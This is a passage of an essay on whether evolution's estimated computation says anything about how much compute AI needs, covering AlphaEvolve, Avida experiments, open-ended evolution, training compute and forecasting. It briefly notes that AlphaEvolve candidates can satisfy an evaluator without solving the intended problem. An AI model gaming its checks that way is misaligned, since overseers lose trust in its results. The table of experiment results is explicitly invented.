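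The factor of 180 is only a rough measure of the penalty. The two models had different designs, and the baseline used plain gradient descent, which usually trains models of that kind less well than the refined versions developers prefer. Matching a stronger baseline could have made the factor larger. If the population had to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, a billion-parameter model would need about 200 million copies, though nobody has tested this.

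Sarkar and colleagues also proved that in very large networks, the average step approaches the gradient if the random change to each parameter shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters. With larger changes, the step can grow without limit on some smooth problems. When their theory guarantees stability, evolution strategies therefore estimate the gradient by trial and error. Their advantage is that they still work when backpropagation can't, as in a network made only of integers.

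The method is still becoming more efficient. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, describe a variant that tests each random direction once instead of twice. At equal running time, it beat EGGROLL in 11 of 14 fine-tuning experiments and did significantly worse in none. Testing once saves at most half the trials for each direction, which is little compared with a penalty that grows with the size of the network.

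These experiments are evidence that selection can improve large networks, but also that it lacks more than speed. Selection can fine-tune a model using 30 copies because gradient descent has already done most of the training. When selection had to train even a tiny model from scratch, a faster computer could compensate only by doing far more arithmetic.

### Language models that propose the mutations

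Another way to reduce the number of trials is to choose better mutations. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses large language models to propose changes to a computer program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to encryption software, describes the process:

1. A person writes instructions, supplies an initial program, and provides an evaluator that can score any candidate.
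2. The system takes programs from its database and puts them in prompts.
3. A language model reads a prompt and writes a modified program.
4. The system compiles and runs the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the system returns to step 2.

The system can also help preserve variety by dividing the programs into separate subpopulations, or by keeping the best program of each length or type even if one of another length or type scores higher.

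DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. DeepMind gave only rough figures for the size of such searches, saying that thousands of samples from a language model could be enough for AlphaEvolve, whereas an earlier system, FunSearch, had used millions.

One of the problems given to ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that Sakana AI released in September 2025, was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. After only 150 candidate programs, it slightly improved on the best published result, which was AlphaEvolve's. Another open system, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

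Newer systems are designed to learn more from each trial. *ExpEvolve* (2026) has a budget of 200 evaluations and records which ideas have been associated with better scores. Shulman and Bostrom said natural selection lacks this kind of record-keeping. When the best score stops improving, the program temporarily changes how it chooses modifications.

Even so, these searches often get stuck. *From Search to Signal* (2026) defines a plateau as at least 100 consecutive groups of proposals that don't improve the best score. On one of its test problems, 12 of 14 runs reached at least one plateau. A system that evaluated candidates faster would reach plateaus sooner but would still need a better idea to leave them.

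AlphaEvolve has a population, inheritance and selection, so it fits the usual definition of an evolutionary algorithm. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study of its use in mathematics, describes the process as a loop that mimics natural selection. But AlphaEvolve's mutations are very different from copying errors in DNA, because they come from a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including programs and mathematics. The model's proposals are usually sensible attempts to solve the problem, so it plays much the same part as the intelligent experimenter in Turing's proposal.

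Comparing only the number of trials leaves out the computation used to give a language model its knowledge. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters to write each token, and a proposal is 2,000 tokens long. At 2 FLOP per parameter, one proposal takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP, and 150 proposals take 6 × 10^16. If training the model took 10^25 FLOP, that is over a hundred million times as much as all 150 proposals. A random mutation takes almost no computation to generate and requires no training.

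People also do much of the work during the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. A candidate can satisfy an evaluator without solving the intended problem, and the expert may notice the missing requirement only after seeing that happen. Faster evaluation wouldn't have removed this part of the delay.

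AlphaEvolve is good evidence that intelligent proposals reduce the number of trials a search needs. But because it starts with knowledge that people have already produced, it is poor evidence that blind selection could produce intelligence if it ran fast enough. Genomes also make some useful mutations more likely, but natural selection had to build up that advantage without such knowledge.

### A function that evolved only with stepping stones

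The most direct test of whether more trials are enough used much simpler organisms. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes experiments with Avida, a world of short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each program is a sequence of instructions from a set of 26. The original ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself.

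The researchers wanted to know whether the programs would evolve EQU, a logic function that compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The programs' only logic instruction was NAND, which outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. A program has to use NAND at least five times, with the right inputs in the right order, to perform EQU.

In the main experiment, organisms also earned processing time for eight simpler functions. The easiest doubled an organism's rate of energy intake, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations of 3,600 organisms for the equivalent of about 16,000 generations of the ancestor. EQU evolved in 23 of the populations.

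In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them. These populations tested more genomes than the earlier ones, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to be shorter and they reproduced faster.

No successes in 50 runs doesn't prove that EQU was impossible without the simpler functions. If the true chance of success were 6 per cent per run, all 50 runs would still fail about 5 per cent of the time. Much longer runs might have succeeded, but blind search has a very large space to cover. The shortest program for EQU that Lenski and colleagues could write had 19 instructions, and there are nearly 10^27 possible sequences of that length. Many different programs perform EQU, so finding any one of them is easier than finding a particular sequence, but nobody knows how much easier.

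The evolution of EQU didn't depend on any single simpler function either. In 36 further environments that rewarded all but one or two of the simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, and at least once in every environment. There were evidently many routes to EQU, provided that enough of the simpler functions were rewarded.

EQU could evolve even when some of the mutations leading to it were neutral or harmful. In one population that the researchers examined closely, it appeared after 111 mutational steps, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The last step before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. A search that rejected every harmful change would have missed this route.

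Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, so a fair test of the theory had to include them. This is a good defence of the biology, but it means that anyone who hopes to evolve intelligence must also find intermediate stages to reward. Lenski and colleagues knew which simpler functions could lead to EQU, but nobody has a similar list for human-level intelligence. If a simulation rewards too few intermediate stages, running it faster will only produce more failures in the same time.

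Other organisms may create rewards that the designer didn't plan. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports a later Avida experiment, in which parasites evolved alongside their hosts. A parasite could infect a host only if the two performed some of the same logic functions, so hosts gained an advantage by evolving functions the parasites lacked. Hosts that evolved with parasites became more complex than those without them. The experimenters still chose the functions and the rule for infection, but the functions that benefited hosts kept changing as the parasites evolved.

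### Billions of generations in a day

Modern hardware can already run some kinds of evolution far faster than nature does. Moreno, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Trackable Island-model Genetic Algorithms at Wafer Scale*, used one very large chip with 850,000 processors. Each processor held a population of 32 organisms and exchanged some of them with its neighbours. The system ran 17,688 generations per second, or about 1.5 billion a day. An animal lineage that has bred once a year since the first neurons evolved has gone through 600 million generations, which the chip could run in less than ten hours.

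Nothing resembling intelligence could have evolved in that time, because each organism was only 128 bits. Thirty-two of them stored its fitness as a number, and much of the rest recorded its ancestry. Mutations raised or lowered the number directly, without giving the organism any ability. Moreno and colleagues wanted to show that they could reconstruct family trees from very large simulations, and they succeeded. They weren't trying to evolve complex behaviour.

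The experiment by Moreno and colleagues nevertheless shows how little we can learn from the number of generations alone. It reached as many successive generations as natural evolution by having almost nothing happen in each lifetime. Matching the total number of organisms would be much harder. Moreno and colleagues estimate that the whole chip could produce about 10^15 organisms an hour. At that rate, producing 10^30, the lower end of Baum's estimate for all the creatures that have ever lived, would take more than a hundred billion years.

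### Why digital worlds run out of novelty

Researchers in artificial life call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new and increasingly complex forms without settling into a stable state. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, from the early 2000s, observes that Tierra and Avida produce a rich variety of organisms at first but "ultimately peter out". *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) concludes that variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction are not enough to sustain novelty.

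In some artificial worlds, organisms can evolve every function that the world rewards. Avida's main experiment rewarded nine functions. In the population that the researchers studied in detail, the descendants eventually performed all nine. They could still become faster or more reliable, but evolving a tenth, harder function would have earned them no extra energy.

A fixed environment can limit evolution even without a fixed list of tasks. In *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility as a Largest-Scale Trend*, organisms' capacity to adapt stops increasing when the conditions for success stay constant, and keeps increasing when they change. The kind of change also matters. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) argues that the environment must keep supplying information that helps the learner do better, and that neither unlimited rewards nor an unlimited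 choice of actions is sufficient. Endless random noise, for instance, is always new, but after a while the learner gains nothing more from it.

Copying errors can also limit complexity, because selection can maintain genomes only up to a certain length. *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (2018) suggests that a system could escape this limit if organisms became better at repairing errors as they became more complex. In *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007), Guttenberg and Goldenfeld argue more generally that complexity stops growing in many models because the rules of mutation affect simple and complex organisms differently. Adding one instruction greatly changes a program of ten instructions but may hardly matter to a program of ten thousand. When they removed this kind of difference from a predator-prey simulation, complexity could keep growing.

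### What newer worlds have achieved

Whether anyone has now achieved open-ended evolution depends partly on what counts as complexity. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, review a family of models that they say can grow without limit. In the latest versions, patterns of coloured cells compete for space on a grid. A hash function scores each pattern by converting it into an effectively arbitrary number, and the higher-scoring pattern copies itself over the lower-scoring one. Patterns can be any size, so there are always larger ones to try.

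The patterns get larger, and the best settings also maintain considerable variety. But Horiguchi and Sayama measure complexity by the size of the patterns that copy themselves. A pattern of a thousand cells may be no more capable than a pattern of ten, since the hash function has no connection with perception, planning or any other ability. Their result shows that size can keep growing in a very simple world, but not that intelligence would.

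*Genesis* (Sharma, 2026), a short report on an open-source platform, describes experiments that removed the programmer's score altogether. Organisms have to survive within limits on energy and other resources, and the program adjusts these limits to keep most of the population alive. In seven of 12 runs of 10,000 generations, the populations kept accumulating lasting genetic changes, but the complexity of their behaviour levelled off in all seven.

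Sharma then let organisms alter their surroundings by releasing a long-lasting chemical, to see whether this would create new opportunities for their descendants. In half of the runs, the organisms used resources to make the chemical but the program didn't release it. The two groups didn't differ after 50,000 generations in each of 20 runs. This is weak evidence about altered surroundings in general, because measured complexity was zero in both groups and there may have been nothing for the chemical to build on. Sharma suspects that the fixed laws of the simulated world cause the plateau and plans to let the laws themselves evolve.

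Some researchers have populated digital worlds with language models instead of simple programs. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world in which such agents act without a goal set in advance. These agents draw on human knowledge, as AlphaEvolve's mutations do, so their achievements aren't evidence that a simple starting population would have reached the same point. The paper also explains that progress is hard to measure because a researcher usually has to decide beforehand which features to track, while an open-ended system may produce novelty in features that nobody thought to measure.

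### Bigger worlds or better ones

In most of these explanations, the fault lies in the design of the simulated world. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) goes further, taking the difficulty of building open-ended models as a sign that scientists are missing something important about how natural evolution works. If so, more computation would not help much until they found what they were missing.

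Too little computation is a reasonable alternative explanation for a plateau in a small simulation. Each Avida population tested on the order of ten million genomes, a tiny fraction of the number that life on Earth has tested. A simulation that seems to have stopped producing anything new after a day might do so again after a million years, and a small one may never contain the rare combination that leads to the next improvement.

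Researchers can separate the two explanations by enlarging the same world and seeing what changes. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) introduces a study in which Alastair Channon did this with Geb, a world where creatures with small evolving neural networks compete. Enlarging only the population, or only the maximum number of neurons per creature, increased complexity up to a point. Enlarging both together kept increasing it, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their size.

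When complexity grows logarithmically, increasing it takes a great deal of computation. If doubling the limits on both population and brain size adds one unit of complexity, adding ten units means making both limits about a thousand times larger. The simulation then has a thousand times as many creatures with brains up to a thousand times as large, so each generation could take a million times as much computation. Extra computation did help in Geb, but a design in which complexity grew faster with size would help far more.

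In Hash Chemistry, too, a larger world did not bring evolution closer to intelligence. When Horiguchi and Sayama enlarged the world without changing its rules, it became able to switch from small, compact patterns to a state in which the largest patterns took over. Changing only the rules, at a fixed size, had useful effects. Letting patterns compete mainly with their neighbours helped them grow, and occasionally scoring two competing patterns together increased the number of different patterns that appeared.

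Living bacteria can evolve a great deal of novelty in a world that looks simple. Lenski, who began the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) with *E. coli* in 1988, writes on its website that the bacteria proved him wrong by evolving new ways of living in their simple flasks. The best-known case came after about 31,500 generations, when one of 12 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. The citrate had been in the flasks from the start. Although the flask is simple, the chemistry inside a bacterium is complex and gives mutations far more material to change than Avida's 26 instructions do.

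The citrate result is also a reason to run experiments for longer. None of the 12 populations, living in identical flasks, had evolved the ability by 30,000 generations, so anyone who stopped the experiment then would have missed it. More time helps when the organisms and their world already make something new possible. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a digital world that has stopped changing needs another million generations or different rules.

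Luck may explain part of the contrast between digital worlds and Earth. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* points out that the observation selection effect applies to our biosphere but not to artificial worlds. We could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution produced observers, whereas programmers also see the simulations that stall. Tierra and Avida may therefore be typical of evolving systems, with Earth as an exception.

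## What present-day AI systems show about the evolutionary estimates

Developers trained the most capable AI systems of 2026 by gradient descent, mostly on text that people had written, rather than evolving them in digital worlds. This training used far less computation than the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. Either most of evolution's computation was unnecessary, or these systems learned some of evolution's results from the text.

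### A lifetime, a training run and an evolutionary history

At Cotra's rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a human brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first billion seconds, or just under 32 years. The table compares that total with the compute used to train three language models and with the evolution anchor.

| | FLOP | Lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| A human brain from birth to 32 | 10^24 | 1 |
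| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10^17 |

In orders of magnitude, Grok 4's run, the largest with a published estimate, is much closer to one lifetime than to evolutionary history.

The number of lifetimes depends on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* preferred 10^14 FLOP/s. At that rate, GPT-3's training would have taken three times as much computation as a brain does in its first 30 years. Published estimates for the brain run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, so a lifetime could take from 10^21 to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. The evolution anchor is more than ten billion times larger than even the highest of these.

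Cotra gave the lifetime anchor, one of her six, only 5 per cent of the weight because she thought the raw figure was far too low. Engineers' products are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and AlphaStar had already used a tenth of a lifetime's computation without having a transformative effect. Later training runs have supported her doubts, since Grok 4 used 500 lifetimes' worth of computation and has not changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI gives the median for this anchor as about 10^28 FLOP. It also derives 10^27 from the brain's speed, although 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds is only 10^24. The 10^27 figure probably includes an allowance for inefficient engineering.

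The lifetime figure leaves out evolution's search for a brain that can learn, while the evolution anchor includes that search along with everything else that nervous systems did. A training run starts with random numbers in the network, but researchers have already chosen the network's architecture and collected an enormous amount of human writing for it to learn from. The meaning of the low training figures depends largely on how much that head start helps.

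### What the systems of 2026 can and can't do

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* put the time horizons of the best models in the range of hours, close to a day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks.

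In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, they also had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

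AI systems have been less successful outside mathematics. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* notes that OpenAI made a mathematical breakthrough, but that AI still struggles to run a business.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to general intelligence. In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), the newspaper Expansión reported. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, was sceptical about earlier models in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025). He expected that AI agents would need about a decade to be able to work like employees, partly because agents at the time could not keep learning on the job.

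### The case that gradient descent bypassed evolution's computation

Cotra's comparison of AlphaStar with the first animals also applies to language models. Grok 4's training used about as much computation as evolution is estimated to have used in 50 seconds. Yet models trained on this scale can write programs and solve mathematical problems that no animal except a human can attempt. For those abilities at least, gradient descent seems to have needed only a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used.

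A defender of the evolution anchor could reply that the figure for one training run leaves out the search for the training method. Researchers had to discover gradient descent and the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, just as the brain's way of learning had to evolve.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope gives reasons to think that this search took little computation. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and Pope doubts that all the tuning of GPT-4 took as much computation as its final training run. He also describes Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, an attempt to copy evolution's two nested learning processes. An outer process searches for a network that can learn new tasks quickly, and an inner process learns each task. The inner process originally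 took 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Other researchers later removed nearly all of the inner computation and got about the same performance.

Counting the researchers' thinking raises the total computation, but not enough to change the conclusion. If 100,000 people had each spent 32 years working out how to train neural networks, their brains would have done 10^29 FLOP at Cotra's rate. That is 200 times as much as Grok 4's training used, but only a trillionth of the evolution anchor.

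This is strong evidence against the assumption that engineers' methods will be only about as efficient as natural selection, but much weaker evidence about how much computation human-level intelligence requires. Suppose someone in 2020 had considered every order of magnitude from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP equally likely. Learning that 5 × 10^26 FLOP was not enough would rule out only the lowest 16 per cent of those orders of magnitude. Models' current abilities are a reason to favour the lower part of the remaining range, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate from them how much more computation is needed.

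### What the models inherited from people

Most of the knowledge in language models comes from people, whose brains had already evolved and who had learned from earlier people, so part of the search for intelligence was done before training began. This is the most serious objection to using the models' training as evidence that intelligence can be found with little computation.

Karpathy compares evolution with pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it is a practical way to reach a starting point for reinforcement learning. To show what evolution provides, he gives the example of a zebra that runs after its mother a few minutes after birth. The foal hasn't had time to learn this by trial and error, so most of the ability must be built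 in. Developers don't know how to repeat evolution, so they train networks to imitate what people have put on the internet, which Karpathy thinks produces something more like a ghost than an animal.

Patel objected that pretraining provides knowledge, whereas evolution can only have provided a way to learn. Like Erdil, he reasoned that the genome is too small to specify every synapse. Karpathy replied that pretraining provides both, because the network learns facts and also develops general methods, such as adapting to examples in its prompt. He thinks the facts may be a hindrance, and would like to remove many of them while keeping what he calls the "cognitive core".

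If Karpathy is right, models learn more than answers from the text. People have written down their arguments, corrections and plans as well as their conclusions, and a network that learns to continue such text may acquire some of the methods people used to produce it.

Karpathy's own experience suggests how much this matters. He worked on OpenAI's early Universe project, which tried to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents started without a language model, and random typing and clicking earned rewards so rarely that they could not learn. Developers now start with a language model when they train agents for this kind of task. Computers have also improved greatly since then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model. But a faster computer would have helped the original agents only if they could have found enough rewards to learn from, much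 as the Avida populations needed simpler functions before they could evolve EQU.

A rough calculation limits how much human thinking the models could have inherited from their training text. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had lived to 32, their brains would have done about 10^35 FLOP in total. This is a generous allowance for the thinking behind the text, since most people wrote nothing that survives. It is 200 million times the computation used to train Grok 4, but only a millionth of the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. To reach the anchor, we would also have to count the evolution of the writers' brains.

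If we count the evolution of the people who wrote a model's training text as part of the computation behind the model, we should do the same for the pocket calculator, which evolved brains also designed. Yet nobody concludes that a machine needs 10^41 FLOP to learn arithmetic. To measure what a model inherited from the text, we need to know how much more computation it would take to acquire the same abilities without it, and that can't be worked out from the computation evolution used to produce the writers.

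Comparing models with children does not settle the matter either. The commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* points out that people could do better than the language models of 2022 after learning from the equivalent of only a few billion tokens. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, learned from 15 trillion. An evolved head start could explain why people need so much less text. But the commenter also estimates that a person's senses take in about 10^15 bits in a billion seconds. Even at 20 bits per token, Llama 3's text comes to 3 × 10^14 bits. People may therefore have learned from more data than the model, though much of what we see and hear is repetitive.

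The inheritance matters less to an engineer than to someone who wants to rerun evolution, because the text already exists and an engineer can use it without repeating the work that produced it. Even if the objection is entirely correct, it gives engineers no reason to expect to need 10^41 FLOP for any ability that a model can learn from text. It does show that the relatively low compute needs of language models are poor evidence that a search starting without human knowledge would also need little compute. Language models also don't show how much compute it would take to go beyond what people have already worked out.

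### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks human text is the wrong starting point. He says in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. In his view, they have no real goal and get no feedback in normal use on whether they said the right thing. He therefore rejects the idea that pretraining supplies useful prior knowledge, because prior knowledge must be an initial belief about something that the learner can later check.

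Sutton would instead build systems that act, observe the consequences and learn which actions earn rewards. He expects these systems to overtake language models because they can keep producing new experience, while the supply of human text is limited. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods that make good use of more computation repeatedly overtake methods built on human knowledge.

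On Sutton's view, even very good mathematical results are weak evidence about the rest of intelligence. He told Patel that mathematics is more like planning, because the consequences follow from the assumptions, whereas a system has to learn how the physical world behaves. He also thinks if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top. Nearly all the computation in Cotra's total took place before there were any humans, so if Sutton is right, language models may have learned the thin layer with little computation and without reproducing most of what evolution's computation achieved.

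Squirrels don't learn everything from experience, because evolution has already shaped their brains. Karpathy makes this point about animals in general, and he isn't sure that any single algorithm can learn everything from scratch. Researchers who follow Sutton would have to design a starting point that does for a machine what an evolved brain does for a squirrel. Finding one may take very little computation, as finding gradient descent did, but nobody has yet shown this.

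Patel returned to the argument in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he compared human data with fossil fuels, which will run out but were still useful for building an industrial civilisation. He also argued that imitation is a form of reinforcement learning in which each attempt is only one token long. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn in something like the way Sutton wants. If that happens, people will have used inherited text to get past the part of learning from experience that takes the most computation, and the successors will still need less computation partly because of human writing.

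### Learning with little or no human data

Some systems have surpassed people without learning from human examples. In its longest training run, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games of Go against itself over 40 days. A professional who played ten games a day for 30 years would play only about 110,000, so the program needed hundreds of times as much practice as a person could get. By most estimates, though, the training took no more than a few times 10^23 FLOP, less than the lifetime total above. DeepMind's MuZero, described in 2019, also learned chess, shogi and Atari video games without knowing the rules in advance.

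These systems show that a machine can surpass people without learning from them, but not how much computation general intelligence would take without human data. A computer can play Go millions of times, and every game has a clear winner. A system that learns to run a business or raise a child can't practise as easily, and people often disagree about whether it has succeeded.

In the 2025 paper *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind tried to automate the discovery of a learning rule, which is closer to what evolution did than training a single player is. Many agents learned in simulated environments while an outer process adjusted their shared learning rule, using gradients instead of selection. The resulting rule outperformed rules designed by people on a standard set of Atari games, and it also worked well in environments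 that the researchers had not used to discover it. This is good evidence that engineers can search for learning methods efficiently, but the environments were still mainly games with scores.

*Absolute Zero*, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, describes a language model that writes programming problems for itself and tries to solve them, while a computer checks the answers. The trained model did better overall in programming and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples. Karpathy said later that year that he had not yet seen a convincing version of self-play for language models. The *Absolute Zero* model also still had an inheritance from humans, because it had learned from human text in pretraining and did without human-written problems only in the final stage of training.

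Small networks can also learn to solve some puzzles without pretraining on text. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) describes a network with only 7 million parameters that solved about 45 per cent of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. It solved about 8 per cent of the tasks in the harder ARC-AGI-2. The network was trained on similar puzzles, all written by people, and it can't hold a conversation or write a program.

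Sharma's digital organisms had even less human guidance, but their behaviour stopped becoming more complex. Learning without human data has therefore worked best where people supplied a narrow environment and an exact measure of success, and nobody has yet used it to produce anything as general as a language model.

### How forecasters stopped using the anchor

Forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a long and uneven record. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8 per cent before 2030 and 47 per cent before 2050.

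Cotra's 2022 update raised these probabilities to 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. She had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI and thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough. AI had also progressed faster than she expected. These reasons made routes that needed less computation look more promising, but none of them involved a new estimate of how much computation evolution had done.

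By 2026 Cotra was working at METR and basing her forecasts of AI's programming ability on time horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that her predictions of 14 January already seemed much too conservative.

The main error in Ajeya Cotra's original model was the rate at which algorithms would improve. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated that the yearly improvement was threefold. Computing power also grew faster than expected, so effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

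The evolution anchor had little to do with the error. Alexander finds that removing every anchor except a human brain trained on tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the model's estimates, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is Erdil's figure for evolution, not Cotra's.)

Faster algorithmic progress would not have brought the evolution anchor down to the scale of present training runs either. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the requirement would fall to Cotra's minimum of 10^36 FLOP in about ten and a half years, instead of the 33 it would take if the requirement halved every two years. But that minimum is two billion times as much computation as Grok 4's training used. The threefold rate also comes from training neural networks on existing data, so it may not apply to a search without human data.

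Only some later timeline models rely on biology. AI Futures Project explains that Davidson's model and GATE, a model from Epoch AI, still use Cotra's method to set the computation required for AGI, while its own AI Futures Model does not. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Model uses METR's time horizons to estimate the effective computation needed for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, also dropped the biological anchors, though he kept Cotra's framework.

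Forecasters had good reason to make this change. In 2020 they had few measurements of general ability to extrapolate, and evolution at least gave them a very high estimate of the computation that might be needed. By 2026 they could measure which tasks models completed and how quickly this was improving. But forecasts based on time horizons assume that the methods behind the improvement will keep working, and those methods still depend heavily on human text. If progress slowed because models had learned all they could from people, forecasters would again need to know how much computation it takes to learn without people.

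### An experiment that could decide between the readings

Researchers could estimate how much computation human writing saves an AI system by training several systems on different amounts of it. Each system would make up the difference with its own experience, and the researchers would record how much computation it needed to reach the same level of ability. The tests would have to use unfamiliar environments, because a system might otherwise pass by recalling text from its training.

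The table gives invented results for two versions of the experiment.

| Human text | If search is efficient | If the text did most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 150 billion tokens | 10^27 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP |
| 1.5 billion tokens | 10^28 FLOP | 10^33 FLOP |
| None | 10^29 FLOP | no success at any affordable scale |

In the middle column, human text reduces the computation needed by a factor of a thousand, but a system without it still needs a trillion times less computation than the evolution anchor. In the right-hand column, a system without human text needs so much more computation that the small amount used in training today would be almost entirely a result of what people had already learned.

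The researchers would have to prevent human knowledge from entering indirectly. Text written by a language model would not count as new experience, since that model was trained on human writing. Karpathy's cognitive core would also be an unfair starting point if someone made it by removing facts from a model already trained on internet text. All the systems could still use gradient descent and a human-designed architecture, because the experiment is meant to measure the value of the text, not of human engineering knowledge.

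If a system trained without text learned to solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems with 10^29 FLOP, the inherited-data objection would be much weaker. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because the cause could be the missing text or a simulated world with too few intermediate rewards. Researchers would need to try several worlds before attributing the failure to the lack of text.

Nobody can afford the larger runs in the table, so the first experiments would have to test simpler abilities, such as working out how an unfamiliar tool behaves and then using it for something new. Researchers could still see how quickly the computation needed rises as they remove the text.
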